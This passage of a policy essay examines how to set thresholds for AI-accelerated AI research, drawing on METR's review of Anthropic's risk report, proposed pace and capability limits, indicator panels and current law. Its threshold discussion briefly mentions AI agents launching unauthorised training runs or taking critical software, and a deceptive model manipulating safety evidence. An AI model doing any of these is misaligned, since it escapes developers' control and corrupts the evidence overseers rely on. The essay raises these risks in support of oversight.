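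Mowshowitz thinks the redactions hint that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right about the general conclusion, since METR relied on more than the index. But METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to interpret it as a whole. An outsider can't infer from this whether the full evidence would support a number above or below two.

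METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Its independence therefore matters more than it would if readers could check the evidence. Donations fund METR, and it controlled its own methods and conclusions, but it needs the cooperation of AI companies to do this kind of work again.

Greater access seems to have meant less openness. METR had published a review of another part of the August risk report, on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, about two weeks earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review but made no redactions. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. The later team saw far more but could make a much smaller part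 of it public.

Outsiders can check some of the assessment without Anthropic's help by testing the released models and recalculating the trend up to the newest of them. If Anthropic releases Models 2, 3 and 4, groups such as Epoch AI could find out whether those models score as well on independent tests as they did on Anthropic's. But outsiders still couldn't check the 80% that METR attributes to AI, because that depends on how people at Anthropic worked and what they would have achieved without AI.

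## What could replace or supplement a single number

METR's estimate for Anthropic would mean something different at a company with fewer chips or slower past progress. Each developer could set its own threshold to account for this, but it would then be deciding how much danger to accept for people outside the company as well.

### The case for a common line

Anthropic uses this point to explain why it no longer promises to keep its own risks acceptably low whatever its competitors do. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." The careful developer would also lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

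The argument is convenient for Anthropic because it excuses the company from a burdensome promise, but the logic is sound. Suppose four developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 19%. That falls to 14% if one developer stops, and to 10% if all four halve their risk.

A common threshold is also easier to enforce. Auditors can learn one test, each developer can see that its competitors face the same limit, and no company can pick a number it doesn't expect to reach. It could make security cheaper too. Anthropic suggests that developers bound by a credible shared regime wouldn't have to defend their models against theft by one another.

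A single threshold would come too early or too late for many developers. Suppose developer A is 48 months from a dangerous model at its usual pace, developer B is 18 months away, and each needs 12 months to build safeguards. If the threshold is a doubling of the usual pace, A has to act when it reaches that speed, even though it would still have a year to spare. B can go 1.8 times as fast without crossing the threshold, and its model would then arrive after 10 months, two months before its safeguards are ready.

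The table compares a single factor with four alternatives.

| Design | What triggers action | Who decides | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One speed-up factor for all | A fixed multiple of a baseline pace | A regulator or industry body sets the number, and an auditor checks it | Too early for some developers and too late for others |
| Common early line, with developer-specific lines above it | Heavy reliance on AI, then a speed-up chosen for that developer | The developer investigates, and an outside body approves its higher line | Investigations become a formality, or developers bargain for lenient lines |
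| Limit on absolute pace | Faster improvement than a fixed yearly amount | The developer or a regulator sets the limit | It holds back developers that are catching up and permits a slow approach to danger |
| Several indicators judged together | A pattern across trials, surveys, tests and work records | A panel | The panel explains away inconvenient results |
| Safety argument | The developer reaches a stage at which it must justify continuing | A third party | Reviewers lack access, independence or the power to refuse |

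### An early line that starts an investigation

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* offers a possible early threshold. The paper came out of a two-day workshop where 20 people from industry, universities, civil society and policymaking agreed on two thresholds, neither of which is a speed-up factor.

A developer reaches Threshold One when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. The paper recommends that by then the developer should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how its models are trained and tested, even if agents do most of the work. The developer should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting training runs that nobody authorised.

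Threshold Two concerns AI agents that could quickly, for example within a year, bring AI to catastrophic capabilities, meaning the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would need help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills, and less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. By the time AI reaches this threshold, a developer should rapidly tell its home government about any potentially catastrophic risks that its accelerated research creates. Its security should also stop well-resourced attackers, insiders and its own AI systems from taking critical software. The paper proposes no metric for Threshold Two and says AI may never reach it.

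Threshold One would suit a shared early warning line because it needs no baseline from an earlier year, so even a new company can apply it. A developer crosses it when AI has, in effect, doubled the output of its research staff. If Kwa's calculation from coding data is right, Anthropic has already crossed it. OpenAI may be close, since its research staff would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents. Doubling research labour may speed up software progress by less than half, so the warning would come well before the pace of progress tripled.

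The paper calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". Using Threshold One as a trigger would take some care because it rests on a hypothetical choice, and staff who like their tools may exaggerate what they would give up for them. But such exaggeration would do fairly little harm if crossing the threshold only obliged the developer to investigate.

The investigation would establish how far the developer is from dangerous capabilities, how long its unfinished safeguards will take, and how much faster its research could go with the compute it has. The developer could then calculate its own threshold, which would be four times its usual pace for developer A and only 1.5 times for developer B. Both would have to repeat the calculation often. For example, after a year at double pace, A would be only 24 months from the dangerous model at its usual pace. If it hadn't started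 on its safeguards, its threshold would have dropped from four times its usual pace to twice.

A developer has an incentive to make the judgements behind these calculations in its own favour, so an outside body should approve the higher line. Crossing the early line has to trigger work on safeguards as well as the investigation. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* estimates that most safety practices take over two years to prepare, and a developer moving at double pace makes four years of progress in two years.

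### Limits on pace and on capability

Davidson's note for Forethought lists a limit on absolute pace as a protective measure. A developer would work out how fast it could improve its models while staying safe with its existing procedures, and promise not to go faster. Suppose testing and outside review take two months for each new model, and the developer doesn't want any model to gain more than three index points over the last one it checked. Its limit is then 18 points a year. If it becomes able to do the same checks in one month, the limit rises to 36 points a year.

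This limit depends on the developer's safety work rather than its past, so it avoids the dispute over baselines. Davidson also thinks it would reassure competitors, who might otherwise feel they had to rush. But he allows a developer to break its limit if it would otherwise fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor", or to replace the limit with a higher one. Two developers could each decide that the other was less cautious, and both would speed up. Davidson's proposal for external oversight would help, because a third party would have to approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly.

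A regulator could instead set one absolute limit for every company. Meta would have broken a limit of 18 points a year with Muse Spark while still behind the leaders. The regulator could exempt companies that far behind. It would be harder to fix the opposite problem, in which a leading developer gains only 10 points a year and one of those points brings a dangerous ability.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed capability limits, which address that problem more directly. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, developers would agree not to pass a certain level, measured by perplexity and other metrics, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would define "well enough" by a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow,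 and the pace of development would depend on how quickly safety research reached each milestone.

The first limit is hard to place. OpenAI measures the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a later model that scored about 0.76 began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a cautious guess.

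Competitors also can't yet check themselves against OpenAI's measurements, because OpenAI took them on a private snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A common limit would need a shared set of text that no developer had trained on, and further measures to cover the later training that perplexity doesn't measure. Mowshowitz says OpenAI admits its test set is small.

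### Several indicators, or an argument for safety

Since every measure of acceleration has a serious weakness, a panel could consider several together. OpenAI argues in its November report that developers should have to track and publicly report indicators of recursive self-improvement, which could provide the data for this. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in September Pachocki had already called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown.

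Mandatory reporting would make companies easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide which combination of results should trigger action. Suppose there are four indicators with independent errors, each with a 70% chance of detecting a real acceleration and a 10% chance of a false alarm.

| Rule | Chance of detecting a real acceleration | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Act if any one indicator signals | 99% | 34% |
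| Act if at least two signal | 92% | 5% |
| Act only if all four signal | 24% | 0.01% |

Requiring two signals works much better here than relying on one. Real indicators are less independent, though, so two signals from surveys of the same staff may provide little more information than one.

The indicators can also conflict. Naam finds that the gap between benchmark forecasts and the tasks that AI completes in practice at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. A panel could reasonably see an emergency or not, depending on whether it trusted the benchmarks or the practical data. If the company appointed the panel, outsiders would suspect the panel of choosing the answer that suited the company. Writing down in advance how many signals require action, and which ones count as separate, would limit the panel's discretion.

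Anthropic's recommendations for the industry rely less on metrics. A developer whose AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research would have to make a strong argument that the risks are contained. The argument would have to address theft or misuse by teams backed by leading states and misuse by insiders, including the chief executive. It would also have to show that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. Anthropic prefers this to a list of required controls because it has found such lists too rigid for future models.

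Such an argument can account for a developer's compute, history and methods, which no common number can. But a weak one can still persuade people who want to believe it. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It adds that by this stage AI may produce much of the evidence, which a deceptive model could manipulate.

Anthropic therefore thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. If governments do this, it wants them to use similar standards of evidence, so that developers don't favour the most lenient country. Until then, auditors and standards bodies could make these decisions under voluntary agreements.

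Anthropic's own process gives outsiders much less power. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk report is adequate. In a full external review, the reviewers see a nearly unredacted version and have 30 days to publish their comments, but they can't block a model. In May, METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report but not the argument for it. If a regulator had been deciding whether the report was adequate, it would have had to either accept a poor argument for a probably correct conclusion or delay a model that was probably safe.

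Developers would still need a threshold to determine when they must make a safety argument. Anthropic's policy guarantees a full external review only if the company concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. In August, Anthropic estimated its speed-up at just below two, so the policy didn't require a review. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, but a less willing company could have used the same estimate to avoid outside scrutiny. An early threshold shared by all developers would be a better trigger, because it would bring in reviewers before the company had reached the conclusion they were meant to check.

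### Acting on an uncertain estimate

Two developers can adopt the same threshold and still behave differently if they disagree about how sure they must be that they have met it. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how confident the company must be that a doubling has occurred. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing from the first week of November in which Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra judged in the same week that Anthropic had already met it.

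METR's estimate is about 2, though METR would not be surprised by values from 1.3 to 3. If danger began when aggregate progress tripled, a developer could act when the central estimate reaches 3, when it reaches 2 (to leave a margin), or when the upper end of the range reaches 3. The table applies these rules to METR's estimate and to two invented ones.

| Estimate and range | Act when the central estimate reaches 3 | Act when it reaches 2 | Act when the upper end reaches 3 |
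|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1.3 to 3), METR's for Anthropic | Wait | Act | Act |
| 2 (1.8 to 2.2), a precise measurement | Wait | Act | Wait |
| 1.5 (0.7 to 3.2), a vague measurement | Wait | Wait | Act |

The outcome for Anthropic depends on the choice of rule as well as the number. The invented cases show a difference between the two more cautious rules. A developer that must act when the upper end reaches 3 has good reason to measure carefully, because a narrower range may spare it an unnecessary pause. It has just as much reason to overstate its precision, so an outsider should set the range. The rule is also hard on a new company with little data, whose range will be wide even if the company is moving slowly.

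Which rule is best depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that the pace has passed the danger line, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *M* the harm that acting would prevent if the danger is real. Acting is worthwhile if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means that

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm and a missed one are equally bad, the developer should act once the probability that its true speed-up is above the threshold passes 50%, which is roughly when the central estimate reaches the threshold. METR gave no probabilities for its range, but a hypothetical 10% chance that Anthropic's true speed-up is above a threshold of 3 would justify acting only if a missed alarm were more than nine times as bad as a false one.

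Some responses surely warrant a lower threshold than others. Suppose that an unnecessary investigation does 1 unit of harm, an unnecessary pause does 20, and either would prevent a net 50 units of harm if the danger were real. The investigation is then worthwhile at any probability above 2%, and the pause only above 29%. At 10%, the developer should investigate and keep working. This is the best argument for a low common threshold with light duties and higher thresholds with heavy ones, since any single threshold would be too low for a pause or too high for an investigation.

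This calculation leaves out the harm false alarms can do. A company that investigates every few months and finds nothing may stop taking the warnings seriously, and its managers may choose less sensitive measurements. However, the harm from a missed alarm can be harder to undo than an unnecessary pause, because a developer can't recover a model that a foreign state has already copied.

Competition also changes the threshold. If other developers would build the same dangerous model a little later, one company's pause might prevent only 10 units of harm instead of 50, which would raise its threshold for pausing to 67%. If all developers followed a common rule, the threshold would return to 29%. A developer acting alone can therefore have good reason to wait for strong evidence even when the industry as a whole should already have paused.

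### What current law measures

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally, and send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use. As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, with similar compute and revenue thresholds. It takes effect in January 2027.

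The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The code of practice that helps companies comply lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider, but it sets no speed-up at which they must act. The EU rules also cover internal use less strongly than California's do. The code calls for companies to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but the Act's duties apply to models placed on the market. They might not cover a model that a developer used only for its own research.

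None of these laws uses acceleration as a trigger. Compute and revenue are easier to check, and using them spares small companies the expense of compliance, as Anthropic also recommends. But they are poor guides to which developers are close to the frontier. By Epoch AI's estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking falls below both compute limits, although it scored almost the same as Grok 4.

Regulators could still use compute and revenue to decide which companies have to report, then use acceleration to decide what those companies have to do next. California already receives regular summaries about internal use. If those summaries had to include the company's pace of progress, the baseline it is measured against and the range of uncertainty, the state could see an acceleration without waiting for the company to report crossing its own threshold.
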